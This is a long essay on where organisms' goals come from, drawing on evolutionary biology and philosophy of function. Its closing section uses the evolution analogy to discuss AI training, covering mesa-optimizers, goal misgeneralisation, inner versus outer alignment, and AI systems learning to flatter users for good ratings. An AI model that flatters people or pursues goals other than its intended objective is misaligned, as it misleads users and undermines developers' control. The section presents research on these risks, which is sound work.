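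In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson traced the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. People who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in every generation that followed. This was so even though children from small families did better at school and earned more, and some of this advantage lasted into later generations. The finding counts against one possible defence of the maximising view, that parents who have few children can spend more on each child and so end up with more descendants.

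So these parents got something they wanted for their children but had fewer descendants as a result. Some people do want as many descendants as possible, and humans can represent that goal in a way that mice can't. But not everyone wants this, because if they did, sperm banks would not need to advertise for donors.

### Mating to death

The male *Antechinus*, a small marsupial, dies after a frantic breeding season when its body breaks down. It is living as its ancestors did, in the place where that way of life evolved, so its death is not another case of behaviour gone wrong.

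Diana Fisher and colleagues explained why selection favours it in *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* (2013). All the females breed during the same short period each year, so their young grow up when insects are plentiful. Each female mates with several males, so a male fathers more young if he mates for longer and produces more sperm than his rivals. High levels of stress hormones let him use up his body's reserves to do this, but they also destroy his immune system.

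Suppose a male who limits his breeding effort fathers four young this year and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to father four more next year. On average he will father 4.4. If a male who puts all his effort into breeding this year fathers six and then dies, selection will favour him, even though he gives up his chance of living longer.

Unlike the mayfly on the road, the *Antechinus* male reproduces successfully, but his case shows that reproductive success can conflict with an animal's own good. If that good includes health and survival, selection has made him do something very bad for himself. A vet who wanted to help him would keep him away from females, which would reduce his reproductive success.

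### Behaving as if fitness were the goal

The male *Antechinus* behaves much as we would expect if it cared only about having offspring. Biologists who study behaviour often start by asking what an animal would do if it had that goal, and this has led to some very good predictions.

It works for helpful behaviour only if we count relatives as well. In *The genetical evolution of social behaviour* (1964), the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread even if it reduces the helper's own reproduction, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Help evolves when

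*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full sisters *r* is 1/2, and for an aunt and her full sister's child it is 1/4. An individual that always followed this rule would maximise its inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

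Red squirrels live alone, but a mother sometimes finds an orphan on a neighbouring territory. Suppose that adopting it would raise its chance of surviving from zero to 30 per cent, but that, on average, 0.1 fewer of her own young would survive. If the orphan is her sister's child, *rb* is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, which is less than 0.1, so she should leave it. If the orphan is her own younger sister, *rb* is 0.15, and she should adopt it. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (2010), Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported five adoptions in the Canadian Yukon. All five orphans were relatives, and by their estimates *rb* was greater than *c* each time. The sample is small, but the squirrels could easily have adopted orphans for which *rb* was less than *c*.

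The most impressive predictions concern how many sons and daughters a mother has. In most species, selection favours roughly equal numbers. If daughters were more common, the average son would have more than one mate, so mothers who had more sons would have more grandchildren.

In *Extraordinary sex ratios* (1967), Hamilton noticed that this reasoning fails for some parasitic wasps. The female lays her eggs inside another insect, and her sons mate with the females that emerge beside them, who are often their own sisters. If she is the only mother there and lays 20 eggs, ten sons and ten daughters would give her ten mated daughters. Two sons could probably fertilise 18 daughters, so most of the other sons would be a waste. If *n* mothers lay the same number of eggs in one place, the best proportion of sons is

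(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

The formula gives 25 per cent sons for two mothers, 45 per cent for ten, and close to half for a great many. The unusual genetics of wasps make the exact figures slightly lower. The formula gives zero for a single mother, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

In *Sex ratio adaptations to local mate competition in a parasitic wasp* (1980), John Werren tested this kind of reasoning on the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. A female that laid her eggs in a fresh host had about 9 per cent sons. A second female that laid in the same host had a larger proportion of sons, especially if she laid few eggs compared with the first. This made sense because her sons could mate with the first wasp's many daughters.

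A wasp can adjust the sex ratio of her offspring without wanting grandchildren. She only needs a mechanism that makes her lay more sons when she detects that another wasp has been there first. Tooby and Cosmides can accept the whole result because they don't object to treating animals as fitness-maximisers in a thought experiment, as long as researchers remember that this is a metaphor. Here, the metaphor predicted the design of the mechanism.

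### Why the metaphor works, and when

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove mathematically that selection justifies this way of thinking. In *The formal Darwinism project in outline* (2014), he compares two descriptions of the same population. One uses population genetics to track how common each gene becomes. The other treats each individual as if it were choosing, from the bodies and behaviours available to it, the one that scored highest on some measure of fitness.

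Grafen proves links between natural selection and whether individuals make the best choice. If every individual makes the best choice, we should not expect selection to change how common any gene is, and no available alternative could spread. Conversely, if both of those conditions hold, every individual is making the best choice. If some individuals do better than others, genes that are more common in the successful ones should spread. When individuals affect one another's reproduction, the measure of success has to be inclusive fitness, and Grafen's proof for this case assumes that the effects add up.

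These results describe what a population of perfect choosers would look like, but they don't show that selection will produce one. Selection can fail to produce the best outcome for every individual, as with the allele (version of a gene) that causes sickle-cell disease. A person with one copy is protected against malaria, but a person with two copies has the disease. Suppose that in a place with malaria, fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Selection stops changing how common the allele is when it makes up about 11 per cent of all copies of the gene. At that point about 79 per cent of people have no copy and about 1 per cent have two, so four-fifths of the population lack the fittest combination, which is one copy. This happens because parents who have that combination can't reliably pass it on.

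This doesn't contradict Grafen's theorem, because a new allele that gave protection without the disease could spread. But it means we can't assume organisms are making the best choice just because selection has stopped changing them.

Okasha, who defends such talk as a metaphor, instead asks what an organism must be like before it makes sense to treat it as an agent. In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he compared the metaphor to saying that a suitcase doesn't want to close, which may be useful but isn't literally true.

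*Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) argues that the metaphor of an organism as an agent requires "unity of purpose": the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. A cheetah's eyes, legs and claws all help it to survive and reproduce, so we can think of the cheetah as one agent. If its eyes had evolved to help it catch gazelles and its legs to help gazelles escape, it would make no sense to ask what the cheetah was trying to do.

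### Genes that don't share the goal

Nothing in nature is quite like that cheetah, but some genes do work against the rest of the organism. In most animals, each parent has two copies of every gene and passes on one of them at random. An allele that raises its own chance of being passed on above one half can spread even if it harms its carriers.

Suppose that each ordinary individual has two offspring on average, so that a rare allele with no special advantage passes to one of them. A cheating allele passes to a fraction *k* of its carrier's offspring instead of half, but it reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction *s*. Each carrier has 2(1 − *s*) offspring, and *k* of them inherit the allele, so it spreads from rarity if

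2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1

If *k* is 0.9, this is true whenever *s* is less than 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44, so the allele can spread even if it reduces its carriers' reproduction by up to 44 per cent. If the reduction is 40 per cent, the number of carriers at first grows by 8 per cent in each generation. If two copies do no more harm than one, the allele eventually replaces its rival. Biased transmission then no longer gives it an advantage, because every copy of the gene is the same, but the allele still harms every individual.

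The calculation assumes that males and females with one copy of the allele both pass it to more than half of their offspring. In house mice, a block of genes called the *t* haplotype has this advantage only in males. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring or more, while a female with one copy passes it to half of hers. The condition for it to spread therefore becomes (*k* + ½)(1 − *s*) > 1, and with *k* at 0.9 the largest loss of fitness at which it can spread falls to about 29 per cent. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth, which prevents the *t* haplotype from completely replacing the normal version.

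*Nasonia*, the wasp that adjusts its ratio of sons to daughters so well, provides an even more extreme example. In wasps, fertilised eggs normally become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Some males carry an extra chromosome called PSR, which travels to the egg in their sperm. Uzi Nur, Werren and colleagues reported in 1988 that PSR then destroys all the other chromosomes from the father. Left with only the mother's set and PSR, the egg develops into a male that will pass PSR on. The father passes none of his ordinary genes to these offspring. It would be absurd to say that he is trying to maximise his fitness by producing them, although they do spread PSR.

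Tooby and Cosmides saw that such conflicts are a problem for the idea of an individual's fitness. Genes in the same body can differ in how they reach the next generation. For example, animals inherit the genes in their mitochondria (the structures that release energy in cells) only from their mothers, so sons do not pass these genes on. Selection favours whatever effects on the body most spread each set of genes that is passed on together. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that no single way of behaving can maximise fitness for all of an individual's genes.

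Bourrat and Barron's relocation test supports the same conclusion. Some retrotransposons pass it, and so does the organism they live in. One body can therefore contain several things that might have goals, and what helps one of them may harm another.

These conflicts would make the metaphor useless if they were everywhere, but most genes are passed to offspring fairly. A gene on another chromosome gains nothing when the *t* haplotype cheats, and fewer copies of it are passed on when its carriers have fewer young. Selection therefore favours genes elsewhere that suppress the cheating. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this to a parliament in which each member acts for itself, but the majority can stop a few members from harming everyone else. This explains why a cheetah looks like a single agent for most purposes, but not necessarily all.

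### When selection makes everyone worse off

Selection can leave a whole population worse off even when every individual does as well as it can for itself. Paul Turner and Lin Chao showed this with the phage φ6 in *Prisoner's dilemma in an RNA virus* (1999).

Researchers grew the phage φ6 on bacteria with about five phages for every cell, so that several often infected the same cell. They grew others with so few phages that most infected cells contained only one. When phages share a cell, each can use proteins made from the others' genes, so a phage that makes less than its share, or takes more, can leave more offspring than its neighbours.

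This seems to have evolved in the crowded cultures. Turner and Chao measured how well an evolved phage and its ancestor each did when rare among the other kind and when among its own kind. They set the fitness of the ancestor among other ancestors at 1.

| | Among ancestors | Among evolved phages |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| Evolved phage | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The evolved phage does better than the ancestor in both columns, so selection favours it whatever the other phages are like. But once it has taken over, every phage has a fitness of 0.83, 17 per cent lower than when all were ancestors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by being selfish, yet all of them would do better if none were.

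If we assume that a phage's fitness varies linearly with the proportions of the two kinds around it, average fitness rises before it declines. In an even mixture, the ancestors have a fitness of about 0.83 and the evolved phages 1.41, so the average is 1.12, compared with 1 at the start. The average falls below 1 only when about four-fifths of the phages are selfish and there are few ancestors left to exploit.

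The phages that Turner and Chao grew at low density did not decline in this way. Most of them shared a cell only with their own descendants, so a phage that wasted shared proteins harmed copies of itself. In *Escape from prisoner's dilemma in RNA phage φ6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve without different phages ever sharing a cell. The resulting phages could resist the selfish ones well enough that the two kinds should be able to coexist. Evolution could therefore change the payoffs that had put φ6 in a prisoner's dilemma.

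Although the experiment counts against the ideas that selection always improves the population and that φ6 as a species has the goal of thriving, it is compatible with treating each phage as an agent with an as-if goal. An agent that wanted to leave more descendants than its rivals would choose to be selfish in both columns of the table, as prisoners do in the original dilemma. The result was bad for all the phages because none of them controlled what the others did.

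### What "the goal is fitness" can mean

The claim that an animal's goal is fitness might mean that the animal represents reproductive success and acts to increase it. As far as anyone can tell, mayflies and wasps don't do this. People do it only sometimes, and contraception would be hard to explain if they generally tried to increase their reproductive success.

They might instead mean that the animal's traits are close to those someone would choose to maximise its inclusive fitness. This is often a good approximation, and Hamilton used it to predict much about wasps. But the traits fit the conditions in which they evolved, which may differ from current ones. Biologists also have to check for genes that spread at the organism's expense and for good combinations of genes that parents can't pass on. The claim concerns one individual's success given what others do, so it implies nothing about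 whether the population will prosper.

A gene's-eye version covers the *t* haplotype and PSR as well as the genes for a cheetah's legs. On this version, selection favours whatever gets more copies of itself into later generations, and organisms usually reproduce well because that is how most of their genes get copied. This version applies more widely because it is a weaker claim about the animal. Saying that PSR "wants" to spread only summarises which chromosomes have become common, and does not describe what, if anything, the wasp carrying it wants.

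## Do goals come from the world, from the organism or from the process that produced it?

When a hungry cheetah chases a gazelle, its goal could come from several places. The gazelle is out in the world, and the cheetah turns when the gazelle turns. The hunger is in the cheetah, which will die if it never eats. The cheetah also hunts because its ancestors raised more cubs when they caught prey. Philosophers and biologists have based accounts of goals on each of these facts.

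### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that goal-directed things always get their direction from outside. Aristotle thought that a bed gets its form from a carpenter, while an oak grows as it does because of its inner nature. Babcock and McShea think that something outside the oak directs its growth too, though unlike the carpenter, it isn't a person.

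Their simplest example is a young sunflower, which turns from east to west during the day to follow the sun. Machinery inside the plant detects the light and makes one side of the stem grow faster than the other, but only the light supplies information about where the sun is. Like the scent of food in water, the light is an external field that surrounds the thing it guides. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship works in the same way. Its electronics steer it, but they couldn't guide it to the ship without the sound.

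Their argument has four steps:

1. A goal-directed thing gets back on course after a disturbance and can find its course from many starting points.
2. To do this, it needs information about where the goal lies.
3. Only something larger, which still surrounds the thing when it strays, can supply that information.
4. So guidance comes from outside, and the parts inside supply only the mechanism.

The light that guides the sunflower is there now, so no future event has to cause the plant's movement, as McShea notes on a research page at Duke University.

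Babcock and McShea argue that an embryo's cells are guided from outside, even though the genes that control its growth are inside them. A gene in one cell of a growing spine, they say, contains no map of the spine. Chemical gradients across the embryo guide the cells to the right places, and these gradients are outside the cells even though they are inside the embryo. If genes did the guiding alone, each cell would need complete instructions for when to move and where to go, like a self-driving car that had no map and instead stored every turn of the wheel for every possible trip.

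The account explains well how an organism finds its way, but not why it goes towards one thing and away from another. Gradients of serine and leucine can have the same shape, yet *E. coli* swims towards serine and away from leucine because of its receptors and the machinery behind them.

Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves towards light early in life and away from it later, because a gene switches. They say this involves two goal-directed systems. Light guides the organism's movements, and something larger than the gene, probably a chemical gradient, controls the switch. Natural selection shaped that gradient, so the guidance ultimately comes from the species' ecology, meaning its food, climate, predators and parasites.

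But the gradient that controls the switch is inside the organism, so "outside" no longer means outside the organism. Similarly, they say that a person's intention to buy bread is external to that person's conscious thoughts, because it brings those thoughts back to bread when they wander to the car keys. Almost any guidance comes from outside some part of the organism if we pick a small enough part, so the claim that guidance is external is hard to test. Levin and Resnik accept that fields help explain goal-directedness, but argue that fields are not enough, because cells interpret them in light of past experience.

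Even the sunflower doesn't depend on the light all the time. Babcock and McShea point out that sunflowers stop turning from east to west in greenhouses with a fixed light. But young sunflowers turn back to the east during the night, when there is no sun to follow, and an internal clock helps to control this (Hagop Atamian, Stacey Harmer and colleagues, *Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits*, 2016). Earlier days may have set the clock, but at night the guidance is inside the plant. Babcock and McShea's more moderate claim in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023), that we need fields as well as mechanisms to explain goal-directed behaviour, is easier to accept.

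### Do similar environments produce similar wants?

Convergent evolution, in which species with separate histories come to resemble each other because they live in similar ways, gives another reason to think goals come from the world. *A biogeographic comparison of two convergent bird families* describes three desert snakes, one from southern Africa, one from North Africa and the Middle East, and one from North America, that all cross loose sand by sidewinding. If unrelated animals also keep evolving to want the same thing wherever it is useful, the explanation seems to lie in their surroundings.

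Some birds' liking for sugar fits this well. Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs and lack one of the two genes behind the sugar receptor that mammals have. *The avian taste system* reports that hummingbirds, sugarbirds and sunbirds have nevertheless all developed strong preferences for sugar. Hummingbirds taste it with a receptor that detects savoury tastes in other birds. According to *A Matter of Taste*, researchers put parts of the hummingbird's receptor into a chicken's, and the hybrid receptor responded to ordinary sugar only when it included all 19 relevant amino acids from one region.

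But the same birds show that an animal's goals also depend heavily on the animal itself. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* reconstructed the taste receptors of extinct birds. The last common ancestor of all hummingbirds had a receptor that responded strongly to sugar, but the ancestor they shared with swifts did not. Many swifts live near flowers full of nectar, but they catch insects in the air, so nectar has had little effect on what they want.

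McShea (2017), in *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence*, argues that thinking species in other lineages, or on other worlds, would probably share our capacities for logic and problem-solving but would be much less likely to share our wants and preferences. That fits the snakes, which converged on sidewinding, a way of crossing sand that can serve different goals, such as reaching a meal, a mate or shade.

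In *The Triple Helix* (2000), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued that organisms partly determine which features of the world matter to them. This is why surroundings alone do little to determine an organism's goals. In his example of a garden with grass and stones, a phoebe gathers the grass for its nest but has no use for the stones, which a thrush uses to break open snails. What matters to an organism also depends on its size. Gravity hardly affects a bacterium in water, but water molecules constantly knock it about, in collisions that a bird wouldn't notice.

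Organisms also change their environment. Hummingbirds feed at some flowers more than others, and this has influenced which plants reproduce and therefore how much nectar there is for hummingbirds to want.

Someone who thinks the world sets goals could answer Lewontin by defining a species' environment as whatever matters to that species. By that definition, the phoebe and the thrush live in different environments even when they share a garden. Similar environments would then tend to produce similar wants, but only because the definition already includes how each animal lives.

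### A stake in staying alive

A bacterium needs food because it is constantly falling apart and rebuilding itself, and many philosophers think that this is what makes its goals its own. The idea goes back to Kant, although he claimed only that people have to think of organisms as having purposes. In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and the biologist Francisco Varela went further and argued that organisms really do have purposes, because they produce themselves. The argument runs as follows:

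1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
2. Some conditions let it continue and others destroy it, so things can go well or badly for the organism itself.
3. When it acts to bring about the conditions that let it continue, it is pursuing a goal of its own.

A hammer has no goal of its own, because it doesn't have to drive nails to keep existing. By contrast, *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes a part of an organism as having a purpose if it helps maintain the organisation that makes the part possible.

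Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio worked this out in detail in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They call something a "constraint" if it channels a process without being used up by it. In a cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that make membrane molecules, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. Both wear out, and the cell can replace each only while it has the other. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence "closure of constraints". They count a system as an agent if it also regulates its interactions with its surroundings to maintain this organisation, as *E. coli* does when it swims towards food.

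A candle flame is a difficult case because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it alight. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all look stable, though the standards for their stability have different origins. The flame doesn't make its own wick or do anything to get more wax when the supply runs low. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also expect an agent to change how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

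Denis Walsh, who defines agency as taking part in one's own persistence, looks for it in what a whole organism does. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* explains this approach with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped the other way, the cheetah would have turned that way too. The cheetah does whatever catching the gazelle requires, so the goal explains why it did one thing and not another. The goal also sets a standard by which turning the wrong way is a mistake. The same description fits an amoeba hunting another single-celled creature, although the amoeba has no legs or brain.

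Fulda thinks both approaches are incomplete. If Moreno and Mossio can describe a cell completely in terms of physical processes, its goals seem to explain nothing further. Walsh makes goals essential to the explanation but doesn't say what physical conditions a thing must meet to have them. Fulda proposes using Walsh's approach to identify agents and Moreno and Mossio's to explain how their bodies make agency possible.

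Another reason to combine them is that behaviour of this kind can't show that a goal is a system's own, since a guided missile would also have turned left if its target had. Fulda says that designers determine a missile's goals, while organisms determine their own. That difference needs a justification, and the best candidate here is that organisms maintain themselves.

Levin and Resnik have a related view, since they look for goals in the information that an organism's cells store and use. But they don't require self-maintenance or even life, and they list viruses among possible agents.

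### Eggs, stings and hunger strikes

The main problem for the self-maintenance account is that organisms do many things that don't help them survive. A fish that makes eggs uses food it could have used for itself. Pacific salmon die after spawning, as male *Antechinus* do after mating. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves part of its abdomen behind and dies. If an organism's goals are about keeping itself going, laying eggs and stinging can't be among them.

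Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argued in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that a self-maintaining system can be larger than one body. Parents produce offspring, which grow up and become parents, so a line of organisms continues partly because its members lay eggs. A defender of this view can treat the honeybee's sting similarly, because it protects the colony, which maintains itself.

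This works well for the bee, because the colony exists now and depends on the result, but less well for the salmon. In *The Organizational Account of Function Is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016), Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued that the reply gives up what made the organizational account distinctive. If eggs have a purpose because earlier eggs kept the line going, then their purpose depends on history, as in the rival etiological account.

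Survival also explains some wants much better than others. Someone on hunger strike may want a change in the law more than they want to live. They have to stay alive to want anything, but that doesn't explain why they want the law changed. Some defenders of the survival account say that people also maintain identities and ways of life, but the argument from cells and membranes gives little support to that claim.

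### The history of selection

An account based on history has no trouble with eggs. It began with a definition that Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973). The function of X is Z if two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

In *Wright on Functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's definition of function includes too much. In his example, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chlorine knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. But nobody would say that the leak's function is to release gas.

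Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this by tying functions to selection. Leaks don't leave copies of themselves, so selection has never favoured one leak over another. Their view is called the selected-effect account, and its argument goes like this:

1. Hearts have many effects, such as pumping blood and making a thumping noise.
2. Animals have hearts today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, and not because they thumped.
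3. A trait is for whatever effect explains, through selection, why animals have it.
4. So hearts are for pumping blood.

A trait's history also explains how it can fail to do what it is for. A stopped heart is still for pumping blood, because the earlier hearts it descends from pumped blood. A sperm is for fertilising an egg, even though almost none do.

The account doesn't need a life force or a cause that acts backwards in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, these were two of the four reasons Mayr gave why talk of purposes remains controversial.

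However, a function isn't the same as a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it hardly counts as goal-directed by the tests described earlier. Millikan connected functions to desires in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In her view, the function of a desire is to help bring about its own fulfilment, because desires helped our ancestors by getting them what they desired. A desire to see Venice can therefore have a function even though selection never favoured that particular desire.

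The account has the odd consequence that a trait's new effect, however useful, isn't at first what the trait is for. If the first bird whose savoury receptor also responded to sugar found nectar more easily as a result, most people would say the receptor was useful for finding nectar. But selection hadn't yet favoured that effect, so on this account finding nectar wasn't yet what the receptor was for. A defender can accept this and say that the effect was a lucky accident until selection preserved it in later generations.

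### Swampman

A stranger case challenges the historical account more strongly. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends.

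Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, and he held that Swampman couldn't really recognise anyone, because he had never met them. The case also bears on goals. Suppose Davidson had been on his way to get coffee. Swampman would walk to the café, and if it was shut he would look for another. Yet selection didn't produce Swampman's heart, so on the selected-effect account it isn't for pumping blood, and on Millikan's version he doesn't want coffee either. Millikan accepted conclusions of this kind.

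She has a reasonable defence, because whether some words apply to a thing does depend on its history. Davidson compared the case to sunburn, since a red mark that looks exactly like sunburn isn't sunburn unless the sun caused it. "Function" may be such a word, at least when biologists use it to explain why a trait exists. "Want" is less likely to be one, because we mostly use it to work out what someone will do next, and Davidson's friends would predict Swampman's behaviour just as well as they had predicted Davidson's.

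A defender might also say that a theory of real organisms doesn't need to cover a creature that will never exist. That is reasonable if the theory is meant only to explain what biologists mean by "function". But if it is meant to explain what wants are, it is fair to ask what Swampman lacks. He would start to acquire a history at once by learning from what happened to him, and it would be strange if he drank his first coffee by accident but his tenth because he wanted it.

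*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), by Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, describes a real case that is a little closer to Swampman, in which an AI model generated the complete genomes of working phages. No phage with exactly these genomes had existed before, but many of the genes closely resemble those of natural phages, so a defender of the selected-effect account can say that the functions came with the genes.

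### Can a process without goals produce goals?

Natural selection could produce organisms with goals even if it has none itself, because a process can produce things with abilities that it lacks. For example, selection produced birds that can fly, although it can't fly itself. A bed gets its purpose from a carpenter who wants somewhere to sleep, but an organism's goals need not come from something that already had goals.

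Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, discuss a computer program that Richard Dawkins wrote to show how selection works. The program starts with 28 random characters, makes copies with occasional errors, and keeps whichever copy is closest to a line from *Hamlet*. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length, but the program found the line in 43 generations. It only worked because Dawkins had supplied the target, and he warned that evolution has no such target. Noble and Noble agree, but they argue that evolution has produced organisms with goals inside them.

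The immune system is their best example. During an infection, some immune cells mutate the genes for their antibodies about a million times faster than usual, or roughly one mutation per thousand DNA letters in each division. Cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply, and the rest die. The mutations are random, but they are concentrated in the antibody genes. A human cell has about six billion letters of DNA, so the same rate everywhere would cause about six million mutations each time it divided.

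The immune system is a good example of goal-directedness produced by natural selection, a process with no foresight. It reliably produces better-fitting antibodies from many different starting points. But it gives little support to Noble and Noble's claim that organisms partly direct their own evolution, because people don't pass their mutated antibody genes on to their children.

Whether selection itself has goals depends partly on the test. A population may keep returning to the same result after a disturbance, which is a kind of persistence. A philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *Darwinian Conundrums* discusses the claim that ants evolved self-sacrifice "in order to" reduce the spread of disease. He thinks the phrase can make sense as shorthand for saying that a population reliably converges on a result. The shorthand doesn't mean that anything represented the result in advance or worked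 out how to reach it.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett agreed that a tool's purposes come from its makers, but argued that ours come from natural selection in much the same way, so they are no more original than the tool's. The comparison shows that our goals can have a source outside us and still be real. But selection can't make decisions about us the way a gardener can decide to give a fork a new purpose. People who use contraception pursue their goals at the expense of reproduction, which selection favoured, even though selection gave them the means to form those goals.

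### One question or three?

The accounts give different results for the main cases:

| | The world | The organism | Its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Nothing guides the drifting particle, but the signal peptide around an infected cell can affect which route the virus takes | It has no goals of its own, because the host cell does the work | Its traits are for spreading, because that is what selection favoured |
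| Bacterium | Chemical gradients guide it to food | It swims to food to keep itself going | Its swimming machinery is for whatever led selection to favour it |
| Person | Smells, adverts and other people guide their wants | They have a stake in survival, which explains hunger better than a hunger strike | Their desires are for getting what they desire, as their ancestors' were |
| Swampman | The world guides him just as it guides a person | He has a stake in survival as soon as he appears | His heart has no function, and on Millikan's view he has no wants at first |

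Babcock and McShea's account, in the first column, can grant Swampman goals because it doesn't require ancestors. Aristotle believed that some shellfish formed without parents when earth, water and air came together in the right way. Babcock and McShea say their account could easily have handled such animals, since the surroundings would have directed how they formed. Nothing directed the lightning that made Swampman, but the smell of bread could still direct him to a bakery, as it could anyone else.

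These results need not conflict, because the accounts may answer different questions about the same cheetah. We have to mention the gazelle to explain how the cheetah knows which way to run. The cheetah itself is worse off when it fails, and its ancestors help explain why it has claws and gets hungry. Levin and Resnik use Mayr's distinction to separate the question about history from the one about mechanism. McShea and Babcock also warn against treating questions about purpose as a choice between two options.

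This removes much but not all of the dispute. A sunflower that turns east in the dark is still a problem for anyone who thinks guidance never comes from inside. Millikan still disagrees with anyone who thinks Swampman wants his first coffee. If a drink had made Davidson sick the day before, Swampman would avoid it too, so he would pass Dickinson's test for acting on a want. Anyone who denies that he wants the coffee has to explain why his lack of a past matters when he would act just as Davidson would.

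## Does evolution show what goals training will give an AI system?

Natural selection favoured fitness, yet it produced people who understand reproduction perfectly well and still use contraception. Some researchers think AI developers could get a similar surprise, by training a system on one objective and finding that it wants something else. Their argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive fitness.
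2. It produced humans, who mostly want other things, even now that they know what selection favoured.
3. Developers also make AI systems by repeatedly keeping changes that improve a score, without choosing what goes on inside the system.
4. So a system that scores well in training may want something other than its training objective, and may pursue it when circumstances change.

People draw both a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will want that objective, and a single example is enough to support this conclusion. The strong one is that advanced systems will probably want things their makers would hate. Whether that follows depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

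### From red doors to squirrels

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked informally why evolution had not made creatures that cared only about their inclusive fitness. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) first put the idea in technical terms. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

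Training is also a search, in this case for good values for the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Hubinger and colleagues call a system found by this search a "mesa-optimizer" if it does its own searching. The standard a mesa-optimizer uses to choose its actions may differ from the training objective.

In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that aims for doors earns the same reward as one that aims for red things. If the agent is later put in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

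Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate this. Plants follow rules that selection built into them, whereas human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and those goals rarely include spreading the person's alleles. They warned in a footnote that they didn't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They meant it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen.

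Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy much more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, they describe a squirrel that hoards nuts. An urge to hoard was far easier to evolve than an understanding of how hoarding leads to descendants. They think AI systems pick up urges in the same way, and give flattery as an example. Developers often train a system on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings fit the goals "be helpful" and "get people to say you're helpful" equally well.

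But flattery differs from contraception. If users rate flattery highly, a system that flatters them is doing what its training objective rewarded, and the developers chose a poor objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment fails when a system pursues something other than its training objective, as people do when they use contraception. To show that flattery is an inner failure, researchers would have to find systems that keep flattering people even when it doesn't earn good ratings.

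### Selection and training compared

Developers train a language model, an AI system that produces text, in at least two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of mostly human writing. Later, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. Both stages normally use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect a score and adjusts them all to improve that score.

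| | Natural selection | Learning to predict text | Reinforcement on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which builds a brain that then learns | The system's own parameters | The same parameters, starting from where text training left them |
| When feedback arrives | Over a lifetime, through offspring | After each batch of text | Often only at the end of an attempt |
| What anyone intends | Nothing | A system that predicts text well, usually to build on later | Success at tasks the developers choose |
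| Whether the data express human aims | No | Yes, along with much else | Partly, through the choice of tasks and scores |

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how much the first row matters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. Training directly adjusts the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024. At two bytes each, those parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

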